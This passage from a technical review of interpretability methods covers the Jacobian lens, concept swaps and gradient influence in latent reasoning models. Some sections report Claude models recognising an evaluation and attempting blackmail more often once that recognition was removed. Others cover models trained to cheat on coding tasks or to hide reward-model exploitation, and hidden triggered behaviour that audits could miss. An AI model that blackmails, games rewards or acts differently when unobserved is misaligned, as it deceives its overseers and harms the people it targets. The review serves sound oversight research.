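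Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". They number layers from 0 to 100, however many the model has. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gives fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards.

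The next test compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediates highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it is not designed for that task.

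The method gave fairly consistent results when the researchers counted only the current position or only later ones, froze the attention weights, or took the median instead of the mean, though freezing attention could increase the directions' causal effect. For Sonnet 4.5, they differentiate the second-to-last layer's state because including the last layer sometimes adds noise. Averaging over as few as 10 prompts was enough to beat the other two lenses, so the influence shared across contexts seems easy to estimate, at least for concepts that a single token can name.

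Outsiders can't repeat these tests on Claude because its weights are not public, but Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma-3-4b, a Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. This result supports the claim that the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts earlier, but it comes from one prompt, and a readout can't establish that the model used the concept. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some of Anthropic's findings on an open-weight model for the invited commentary.

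### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses a concept that the lens lists, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors of the two words, and $V$ the matrix with these two columns. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the state's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$. The intervention swaps the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the state alone:

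$$h' = h + V(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

If the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", swapping them subtracts 2.5 times the spider vector and adds 2.5 times the ant vector. The researchers do this at every token position over a range of layers. The swap changes the model's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from "8" to "6".

Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The test is demanding because the answer has to change to a specific word that the researchers predicted in advance. Swapping the answers directly took effect later than swapping the intermediates, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against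 the possibility that the spider vector already contains some of the vector for "8" and the swap just replaces the answer.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all at once. The full test in the paper covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. Swaps succeeded most often for countries, in 42 of 48 trials, compared with none of 48 for number words and 76 of 192 overall. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the overall total to 101. Swaps failed most often where the original concept's vector was only weakly present, so the model may represent small numbers along directions that the lens doesn't find.

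### A small share of the state

J-lens vectors account for little of a state's variation. Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed states by adding these vectors one at a time, and found that after about 25, another vector improved the reconstruction of a typical state no more than a random direction would. Together, those vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. They also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several tokens often describe the same thing, as Dehaene and colleagues point out. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the readout at once.

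To find out how much this small share matters, the researchers built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging states from prompts that involve the concept. They split each vector into a part made of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one test, the model named an item it had silently chosen, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the top five outputs. In the other, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the top output.

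| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance in the first test and about 10% to 15% in the second. In the last row, the researchers changed the remainder but kept the J-lens coordinates at their values from the unaltered run. The resulting effect, a natural direct effect in Pearl's sense, is close to zero, so the remainder acts mostly by changing J-lens coordinates in later layers.

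The naming result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The result for two-step questions is more surprising, since the model never outputs the intermediate answer. Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of human conscious access, but take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

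### Listed but unused, used but not listed

Whether the model uses a listed concept depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish that never names its language, along with one of four tasks: continuing the passage, spotting a sentence in another language, naming the language, or answering a question that depends on the language. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often for all four. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state. The model called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author in its language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answer in nearly every trial of the naming and question tasks and had little effect on the other two.

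Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readout. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of the current line's length, yet the readouts contain essentially no numbers. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties does not move the line break. When the model is asked for the length of a line, it answers "46", and the readouts contain numbers at many positions. The same swap then changes the answer to "65". Appearing in a J-lens readout is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a concept to influence a particular output. The readout is based on average influence over many contexts, so an overseer has to intervene to find out whether a concept affects the output in a specific context.

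The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was essentially unchanged. Performance on translation, summarising and analogies fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. On school arithmetic problems, performance dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

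These ablations are weaker evidence than the swaps, because any disturbance may harm difficult tasks more than easy ones, whereas a swap succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer.

### Signs that a model has recognised a test

An overseer might use the lens to look for considerations that a model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As the model read the emails, the readouts included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The last two suggest that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial.

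The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and ran the scenario 180 times with the removal and 180 times without it. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, or 7%. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The removal is fairly good evidence that recognising a test contributed to the good behaviour, which the readouts alone could not have established. But the comparison was with unaltered runs, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model rather than from removing these particular concepts.

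The researchers built a general measure of test recognition from the scores of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average score of 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a method based on a natural-language autoencoder, a trained system that describes states in sentences. That method had flagged 198 of some 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The lens score was higher at a flagged position than at an unflagged one about 85% of the time. Since only 0.2% of positions were flagged, an alarm with this accuracy would probably produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary use lowered the average score on all of them, as it should, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

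### Models trained to have hidden aims

Researchers have also tried the lens on two models deliberately trained to misbehave. The first was trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on such tasks, and began to cheat often. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests and used the lens to read its internal state at the first word of its reply, which they fixed as "I". For a request to check credit-card numbers, the readout contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while the comparison model's contained "code", "request" and "prompt".

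It is less clear whether these words represent an intention. They were already prominent after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. A model trained on many documents about cheating might have such words active while it writes code, whether or not it is about to cheat. The researchers report only readouts for this model, not interventions, so either explanation could be correct.

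The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even for the prompt "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in a comparison model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. However, the researchers already knew the model's hidden aim, so they knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have had to pick them out from unremarkable words such as "chat" and "assistant".

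In a more realistic test, an AI agent used the lens's readouts to judge 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. On four of the six, it did about as well as an agent using the natural-language autoencoder. On a transcript where the user asked for an odd number but a stated reward function favoured even ones, it scored 4.5 out of 10, against 10 for the other agent. It had found "reward" in the readout but couldn't tell how the model interpreted it. The correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so the test favours the autoencoder and gives the lens no credit for anything the autoencoder missed.

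Better causal evidence comes from a training experiment on Haiku 4.5. The researchers interrupted tasks partway, asked for a reflection on what principles applied, and trained the model on written reflections. They then tested it without asking for any. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. In a second test, with role-plays that contained deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it to 0.23. But in this test the removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect did not depend on what training had added.

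### What the lens can miss

The lens can only list single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by averaging states from passages in which a given word comes next, then adjusting for how states vary in general. These directions worked about equally well for words of any length, but they sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

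The lens's readouts in the first third of the layers may be noise because these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or because the average fails when so much computation still lies ahead. The researchers looked for a change at that depth without using the lens. They blended the embeddings of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly as they varied the blend. From about layer 38, where readouts start to make sense, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that the model's processing does change around that depth, but the lens could still be missing content in earlier layers.

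Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts for human review. They don't claim it is enough to monitor a model, since a harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass these directions, as the line breaks do.

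## Influence across a chain of latent thoughts

In an ordinary language model, a state influences the next token through the layers above it. In a latent reasoning model such as Coconut, an early thought may pass through the whole network several times before the model answers, and a backward pass still gives the derivative of the answer with respect to that thought. Interpreting that derivative is harder, and much of the evidence comes from experiments that remove or replace thoughts. The experiments on chains of latent thoughts used models with 124 million to about four billion parameters, so their results may not hold for frontier systems.

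### A sum over paths

Once a thought enters the model at the next position, every later position can attend to the states computed there. The first thought can therefore affect the third by changing the second, or directly through attention even if the second stays fixed.

Let $A_{ts}$ be the Jacobian of thought $h_t$ with respect to an earlier thought $h_s$, with the thoughts in between held fixed. Let $b_s$ be the derivative of the answer's logit $y$ with respect to $h_s$, with all later thoughts held fixed. With three thoughts, the total derivative with respect to the first is

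$$\frac{dy}{dh_1} = b_1 + b_2A_{21} + b_3A_{31} + b_3A_{32}A_{21}$$

As with path coefficients, each term is the product of the derivatives along one path. A path from the first of six thoughts can include or skip each of the five later ones, so there are $2^5 = 32$ paths. The longest path passes through every thought, and its term has six factors.

If each step along this longest path multiplies a small change by 0.5, then after six steps the change shrinks to $0.5^6$, or about 0.016, of its original size. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, the change grows to about 11 times its original size. Researchers call these effects vanishing and exploding gradients.

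The total derivative can behave quite differently from the contribution of the longest path. In a chain of six thoughts, if every direct link between two thoughts or from a thought to the answer has a gain of 0.5, the total derivative is 0.5 for the sixth thought and about 3.8 for the first. The first thought has more influence because it has 32 routes to the answer, while the sixth has one. Contributions from paths with opposite signs may also cancel.

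With vectors, the gain also depends on direction. If each step multiplies one coordinate by 1.5 and another by 0.5, then equal initial changes to the two coordinates will differ by a factor of 729 after six steps. A chain can therefore concentrate sensitivity in a few directions if successive steps stretch the same ones. If one step doubles a coordinate and the next halves it, the gain over the two steps is 1.

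### Why very small and very large values mislead

A vanishing derivative might mean that the model doesn't use an early thought, or that it stores the thought's content robustly. For example, a thought might be a single number $x$ that each step replaces with $\tanh(2x)$. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, a number near 0.96 or −0.96 stays near that value, so the chain can store a yes or a no.

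At 0.96, each step shrinks a small change to about a sixth of its size, so the derivative after six steps is about 0.00002. Yet replacing the starting value with −0.96 reverses the sign of the final value. The derivative is tiny because the chain corrects small errors, as a reliable memory should.

Exploding derivatives mislead in a different way, by overstating how much a change affects the result. At $x = 0$, the same function has a derivative of 2, so the derivative over six steps is 64. Extrapolating from this derivative, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 should raise the final value by 6.4, but tanh never exceeds 1, and the actual rise is 0.95. The large derivative correctly shows that the starting point is close to a boundary between two outcomes, but not that this thought matters 64 times as much as one with a derivative of 1.

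### Removing all the thoughts

The test in which Coconut needed its thoughts for arithmetic but not for a logic task was part of a larger comparison. Aswal and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama (1.24 billion) models for each task. The arithmetic problems came from GSM8k. The logic task, ProsQA, which they call graph-hopping, states a set of relations and asks which of two conclusions follows from them, so the model has to find a path through a graph.

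Besides Coconut and CODI, they trained two controls. The pause control follows Coconut's format and training stages but puts learned vectors in the thought positions, so no thought feeds into the next. The shuffled control is a Coconut model that draws 30% of its training examples from other stages, which disrupts the gradual replacement of written steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the thoughts and then without them.

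| Model | GPT-2, graph-hopping | GPT-2, arithmetic | Llama, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause control | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Shuffled control | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

On graph-hopping, only the shuffled GPT-2 relied on its latent thoughts, and only slightly. None of the Llama models lost any accuracy on that task, but most models lost a lot of accuracy on arithmetic.

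A large loss doesn't establish that the model reasoned through a chain of thoughts. The pause control on Llama lost 23 percentage points, slightly more than Coconut, even though the control's thoughts don't feed into one another. The extra positions may simply let the model do more computation.

The shuffled GPT-2 did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, possibly because its training kept returning to stages with more written steps, so it could write out its reasoning when the thoughts were missing. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained to write out every step. The improvement did not occur with Llama, so it isn't a general property of this training method.

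### Putting the right thoughts into the wrong problem

A model may use its thoughts when they are present and find another route when they aren't. To test this, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that inserts states from a first run into a run on a partner problem with a different answer. The score is the share of the gap between the two outputs that the inserted states close:

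$$1 - \frac{\text{distance from the first run's output, with the patch}}{\text{distance from the first run's output, without it}}$$

The distance is the KL divergence, averaged over the answer's tokens. A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the first answer, and a negative score means the patch increases the distance.

For the GPT-2 Coconut on graph-hopping, the reported average distances imply that restoring the prompt positions closes about 90% of the gap, while restoring all the thoughts closes about 7%. On arithmetic, restoring the prompt positions closes 52% of the gap and restoring all the thoughts closes 69%. The arithmetic thoughts therefore carry information that can largely override the wrong prompt, which agrees with the removal test.

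Restoring any one of the first three arithmetic thoughts closes about 40% of the gap, while restoring only the fifth closes 21% and only the sixth 7%. Early thoughts have more influence here despite being further from the answer, which they have more routes to reach. The single-thought figures add up to more than 180%, but restoring all the thoughts together closes 69%, so much of what one thought restores must overlap with what the others do.

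On Llama, restoring all of Coconut's arithmetic thoughts by patching closes only about 20% of the gap, even though removing them cuts accuracy by almost two thirds. These results are compatible because patching doesn't measure contributions that the thoughts make equally to every problem.

### Directions found from the gradient

Aswal and colleagues then used derivatives to find which directions within a thought influence the answer. At each thought position, they compute the gradient of the loss on the correct answer with respect to the thought for every problem. This gradient includes all the paths through later thoughts. They stack the position's gradients into a matrix and use a singular value decomposition, which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much of the gradients they account for. They keep enough of the top directions to account for 95% of the gradients.

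Let the columns of $B$ be the directions they keep. The part of a thought $h$ that lies along them is $BB^\top h$, and the intervention multiplies only that part by a number $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the loss-sensitive part, and values above 1 amplify it. As a control, the researchers do the same with an equal number of random directions.

In GPT-2, where a thought has 768 coordinates, Coconut needed about 12 directions on graph-hopping and 127 on arithmetic, while CODI needed about 33 on graph-hopping and 36 on arithmetic. In Llama, one or two directions were enough for every model on graph-hopping, but Coconut needed about 300 for arithmetic. These figures come from gradients pooled over many problems, so the number for any single problem could be smaller.

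The next table shows what happened to GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy, in percent, when the researchers removed these directions from the thoughts.

| Model | Thoughts intact | Loss-sensitive directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Pause control | 26.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
| Shuffled control | 30.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |

For Coconut, removing about a sixth of the directions does nearly as much damage as removing the thoughts entirely. The comparison with random directions is fair because both removals take out a similar share of a thought's length, about 37% for the loss-sensitive part and typically about 41% for 127 random directions. This is good evidence that the gradient finds directions that matter when they are actually removed.

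The shuffled control does better without any thoughts but much worse with damaged ones. So whether a model needs its thoughts depends on what replaces them. With no thoughts, it can apparently solve the problem another way, but it still relies on them when they are present.

On graph-hopping, removing the loss-sensitive directions had practically no effect. This is only weak evidence that they have no influence, because they contain just 2.6% of the length of a Coconut thought, so removing them barely changes it. Amplifying them to 25 times their normal size changed 2.4% of Coconut's answers, and amplifying them to 100 times changed 34.4%. Amplifying random directions 100-fold changed only 1.2%, even though this typically altered the thought more, because random directions contain more of it. The pause control behaved similarly to Coconut, while CODI's answers hardly changed under either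 kind of amplification.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that a thought the model doesn't need may still be able to steer its output. The experiment supports this, but it amplified a component to 100 times its usual size, which doesn't happen to Coconut thoughts in normal use. It therefore doesn't show how thoughts affect the output on ordinary problems.

On arithmetic, the gradient's advantage over random directions reverses as the changes get larger. Doubling the loss-sensitive part of CODI's thoughts changed 24.6% of answers, compared with 10.7% for random directions. Scaling to ten times normal size changed 37.5%, compared with 58.2% for random directions, and Coconut showed the same reversal. A gradient identifies the directions in which small changes matter most, but a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt the calculation.

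The results stayed nearly the same when the researchers used the loss on the model's own predicted answer instead of the correct one. They also checked whether how much the thoughts change from step to step could be a simpler sign of influence, and found that a chain that hardly changes can still have a large influence on the answer. In GPT-2, Coconut's graph-hopping thoughts were almost copies of one another and their loss-sensitive directions barely moved, while both changed more on arithmetic. On Llama, Coconut's arithmetic thoughts were nearly static too, but removing them still lowered its score by 21 points.

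### Changing one thought at a time

Li and colleagues overwrote a single thought with zeros and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI in GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, on GSM8k and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Zeroing one thought often changed 10% to 20% or more of the arithmetic answers, but mostly less than 10% of the commonsense ones. The rates varied with the thought's position and in several cases peaked in the middle of the chain. Answers changed more often in Coconut than in CODI. They changed less often in stronger models, which suggests that much larger models may not depend on individual thoughts as much.

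The researchers also stopped the chain early and made the model answer immediately. On CommonsenseQA, the first few thoughts were enough for most of the questions the model ever answered correctly. On arithmetic, the number of problems solved often kept rising up to the sixth thought. The researchers counted a problem as solved from the first stop that gave the right answer, so this number can't fall even if later thoughts make the answer wrong.

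Li and colleagues changed the thought at one step and measured how this shifted the answer distribution read out at a later step. In models that write out their reasoning, the strongest influences were mostly between neighbouring steps, but in latent models they often skipped over steps. In Coconut, they often ran from an early thought straight to the last.

They interpret these jumps as influence that bypasses the steps in between. The measurement doesn't establish this, because the model recomputes the intermediate thoughts after the change. If each thought affected only the next one, with a gain of 1.5 per step, a change to the first thought would also have its largest effect at the end. Separating direct influence from influence through the intermediate thoughts would require holding those thoughts fixed, as in the direct derivatives $A_{ts}$. The architecture does allow influence to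 skip steps, but the size of this direct influence remains uncertain.

### Influence lost during training

Coconut's accuracy on graph-hopping without using its thoughts raises the question of whether it ever used them. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama at many points during training. For 405 of the 500 test problems, they found a small edit to the stated relations that switched the correct answer to the other option, and they verified the switch with a search algorithm. They then measured how often a model that had answered the original problem correctly also gave the new correct answer after the edit.

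When Coconut's training on GPT-2 went from two latent thoughts to three, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of edits it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, Coconut followed 16.6% of edits, while a model that writes out its steps followed 72.5%. CODI followed 3.8%, and almost none early in training.

On 345 problems, a late Coconut checkpoint got 96.8% right after an edit that left the answer unchanged, but only 20.9% after one that changed it, so the failures aren't due to the edits confusing the model in general. The model had apparently learned to predict the answer from something other than the path through the graph.

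Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent thoughts at once with zeros, averages or random noise of the same length. In GPT-2, the answers became less sensitive to all three replacements as training went on. This also happened within individual problems. For those where Coconut stopped following the edit, noise at first reduced the model's preference for its chosen answer to the edited problem by 1.71 (measured as a difference in log-probability). The reduction fell to 0.58 one epoch later and to 0.20 by late training.

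The choice of replacement mattered more on Llama. At the end of training, noise changed 1.4% of CODI's answers, average thoughts changed 0.4%, and zeros changed 36.9%. An unfamiliar input can disrupt a model even when the content of the original thought hardly matters. This is also a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' zeroing experiments.

Jin and colleagues delayed one of Coconut's transitions by six epochs to test whether replacing written steps caused the loss of responsiveness. The loss also came six epochs later. They then trained each new thought to predict the first word of the concept that the replaced step would have reached. The final share of edits that the model followed rose from 10% to 30%, and accuracy also rose. This remedy has been tried only on GPT-2 and one task.

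Sensitivity to noise doesn't always decline during training. On arithmetic problems where the model had to produce a number, noise changed more answers as training progressed. The trend reversed for another Coconut model trained to choose between two answers to the same problems. The answer format may explain the difference, but these were separate models, and the wrong options could have introduced shortcuts.

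These interventions agree with the gradient results that open-ended arithmetic depends on latent thoughts and that graph-hopping mostly doesn't, at least in fully trained models. They agree less about which thought matters most. Zeroing a thought often has the largest effect in the middle of the chain, while restoring thoughts in Coconut works best near the beginning.

### How gradients vary along the chain

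The gradients themselves can be very uneven. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2 on arithmetic with six latent steps, using only the final answer as the target. They measured the length of the loss gradient at each step:

$$G(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \right\rVert$$

The gradient was strong at the first step and weak at steps two to six. The model did no better than one trained to answer without any reasoning.

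Chen and colleagues call this gradient attenuation, but it differs from the ordinary vanishing gradient, which would be weakest at the first step, the one furthest from the answer. They suggest that the model takes a shortcut and relies mainly on early positions. The first thought also has more routes to the answer, which may contribute, but that alone would produce a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop after the first step.

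A loss gradient also depends on how wrong the model is. By the chain rule, every thought's gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, which shrinks as the model approaches the right answer. All six thoughts share this factor, so one can still compare steps within a problem if the thoughts have similar lengths. But a gradient that shrinks during training may only mean that the model has learned the task.

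When Chen and colleagues replaced written steps gradually, as in Coconut, the gradients rose sharply at each transition, but only if they also reset the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates and keeps a memory of earlier gradients. They take the rise as a sign that the model is adapting to its new thoughts. But on graph-hopping, Jin and colleagues found that the model stops following edits at these transitions. A large training gradient shows that changing the thought would change the loss, but the model may respond by learning to rely on something else.

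### Which words respond to latent states

Derivatives can also show which parts of a written answer are most sensitive to latent states. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) inserts a short row of adjustable vectors at a middle layer, between the prompt and the model's written reasoning. The vectors start as the model's states for the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." For each problem, the method adjusts the vectors over several rounds to increase a score that the model gives its own answer, without changing the model's weights.

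These vectors don't form a chain, because none of them feeds back in as a later input. Every written token can attend to all of them, so its gradient reaches them through the upper layers without passing through six full runs of the network. Yu and colleagues held the written text fixed, differentiated each token's log-probability with respect to the vectors, and measured the gradient's length. They did this in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "then" had the largest gradients on all three sets, ahead of numbers, explanations and formatting.

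They conclude that the vectors mainly influence how the model moves from one step of reasoning to the next. But connecting words may have larger gradients simply because they are less predictable. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Within an equation, the next symbol is often nearly certain, so its gradient would be small even if the vectors affected every logit equally. Comparing connecting words with other words of the same probability would help separate the two explanations.

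Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, adjusting the vectors along the gradient raised average accuracy from 62.0% with fixed vectors to 66.6%. Moving the vectors in random directions gave about 64.2%, so nearly half of the gain came from trying different vectors rather than from the gradient's direction.

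## What an exact derivative still does not show

Curvature, saturation and averaging all make a derivative differ from the effect that researchers use it to estimate. Even if researchers could correct for all three, an exact derivative would still leave out some facts about the model.

### Causes that cover for each other

Suppose $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ and both states equal 1. The sum is 2, and the output stays at 1 for any sum above 1, so both derivatives are 0. Setting either state to 0 lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

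This resembles saturation, but the usual remedy of averaging the gradient as $h_1$ goes from 1 to 0 also gives 0. So does an exact patch, because the output doesn't change when only one state moves. If both states move to 0 together, the average gradient is 0.5 for each, and each gets credit for half of the output. But researchers would have to know which states to move together. GPT-2's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and a redundant group may be larger than a pair.

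In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares this to a philosophers' example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it, so whether the bottle breaks doesn't depend on either throw alone. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found this exact pattern in a large language model, where similar components usually add to one another's effects and can each be detected.

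Ablating one part of a model can trigger backups in other parts, which compensate for the loss but otherwise matter little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found such compensation between attention layers even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual attention heads in several models, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

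*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, where three heads help write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the correct name (a difference between two logits) only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads made up most of the loss by raising their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. For example, let $y = s + (1-s)b$, where the main component $s$ and the backup $b$ both equal 1. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $1 - s = 0$, and removing $b$ changes nothing. Once $s$ is removed, the derivative with respect to $b$ becomes 1.

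Researchers can find a backup by measuring again after removing the main component. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their ablation effects grew once the three main heads were removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best gradient-based score on the intact model. The same before-and-after comparison with AtP\* scores gave 93.8%, so researchers can find these backups with derivatives if they also compute the derivatives after removing the main heads.

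However, researchers have to know what to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance. On a broader set of mechanisms, their score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these components oppose the main one all along, rather than becoming active when it is removed, and that removing it only releases this opposition. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 later directions, 68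 changed their contribution reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons.

If compensation works this way, an exact total derivative includes it, while the direct derivative measures only the main neuron's own effect.

The two accounts may be closer than they seem. The backup heads in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before the removal, so they weren't fully inactive, and Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in that circuit follow their straight-line rule. But the rule holds only within the normal range of activations, and their main experiments cover a single task. Some behaviours may also lack a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no strong compact backup after removal of the circuit that handles animacy, the difference between living and non-living things, although the search could have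 missed redundancy spread over many components.

### Behaviour beyond a threshold

Suppose a model's output is $y = \max(0, h - 5)$, where $h$ is an internal state. At $h = 2$, the output and all its derivatives are 0, as they would be for a model that always outputs 0. Derivatives at $h = 2$ therefore cannot show that the first model outputs 1 at $h = 6$.

Now suppose $h$ measures how closely a prompt matches some rare condition, such as an unusual phrase or signs that nobody is checking the output, and stays near 2 on ordinary prompts. An auditor could compute the exact derivative on every prompt in a large test set and get zero each time, so averaging the derivatives wouldn't help. If the condition occurs in one prompt per million, a random sample of a million prompts will miss it about 37% of the time.

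Real networks often have smoother switches, whose derivatives are not exactly zero away from the threshold. If the output is $\sigma(10(h-5))$, the derivative at $h = 2$ is about $10^{-12}$. Rounding errors elsewhere in the calculation would probably hide a number that small.

An auditor can instead raise $h$ in steps until the output changes. This works in the toy model because there is only one number to vary. A state with 4,096 coordinates can change in countless directions, and a gradient of zero doesn't indicate which to try. Even if the auditor finds a change that triggers the behaviour, they still need to learn whether any real prompt can produce that change.

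### An impossibility theorem and its scope

Some methods measure the effect of larger changes by comparing an input with a distant baseline, such as an all-black image. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced one such method, DeepLIFT, partly to credit features even where the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients and SHAP also use baselines, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

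Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some baseline methods can fail to show how a model behaves near the input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

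An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

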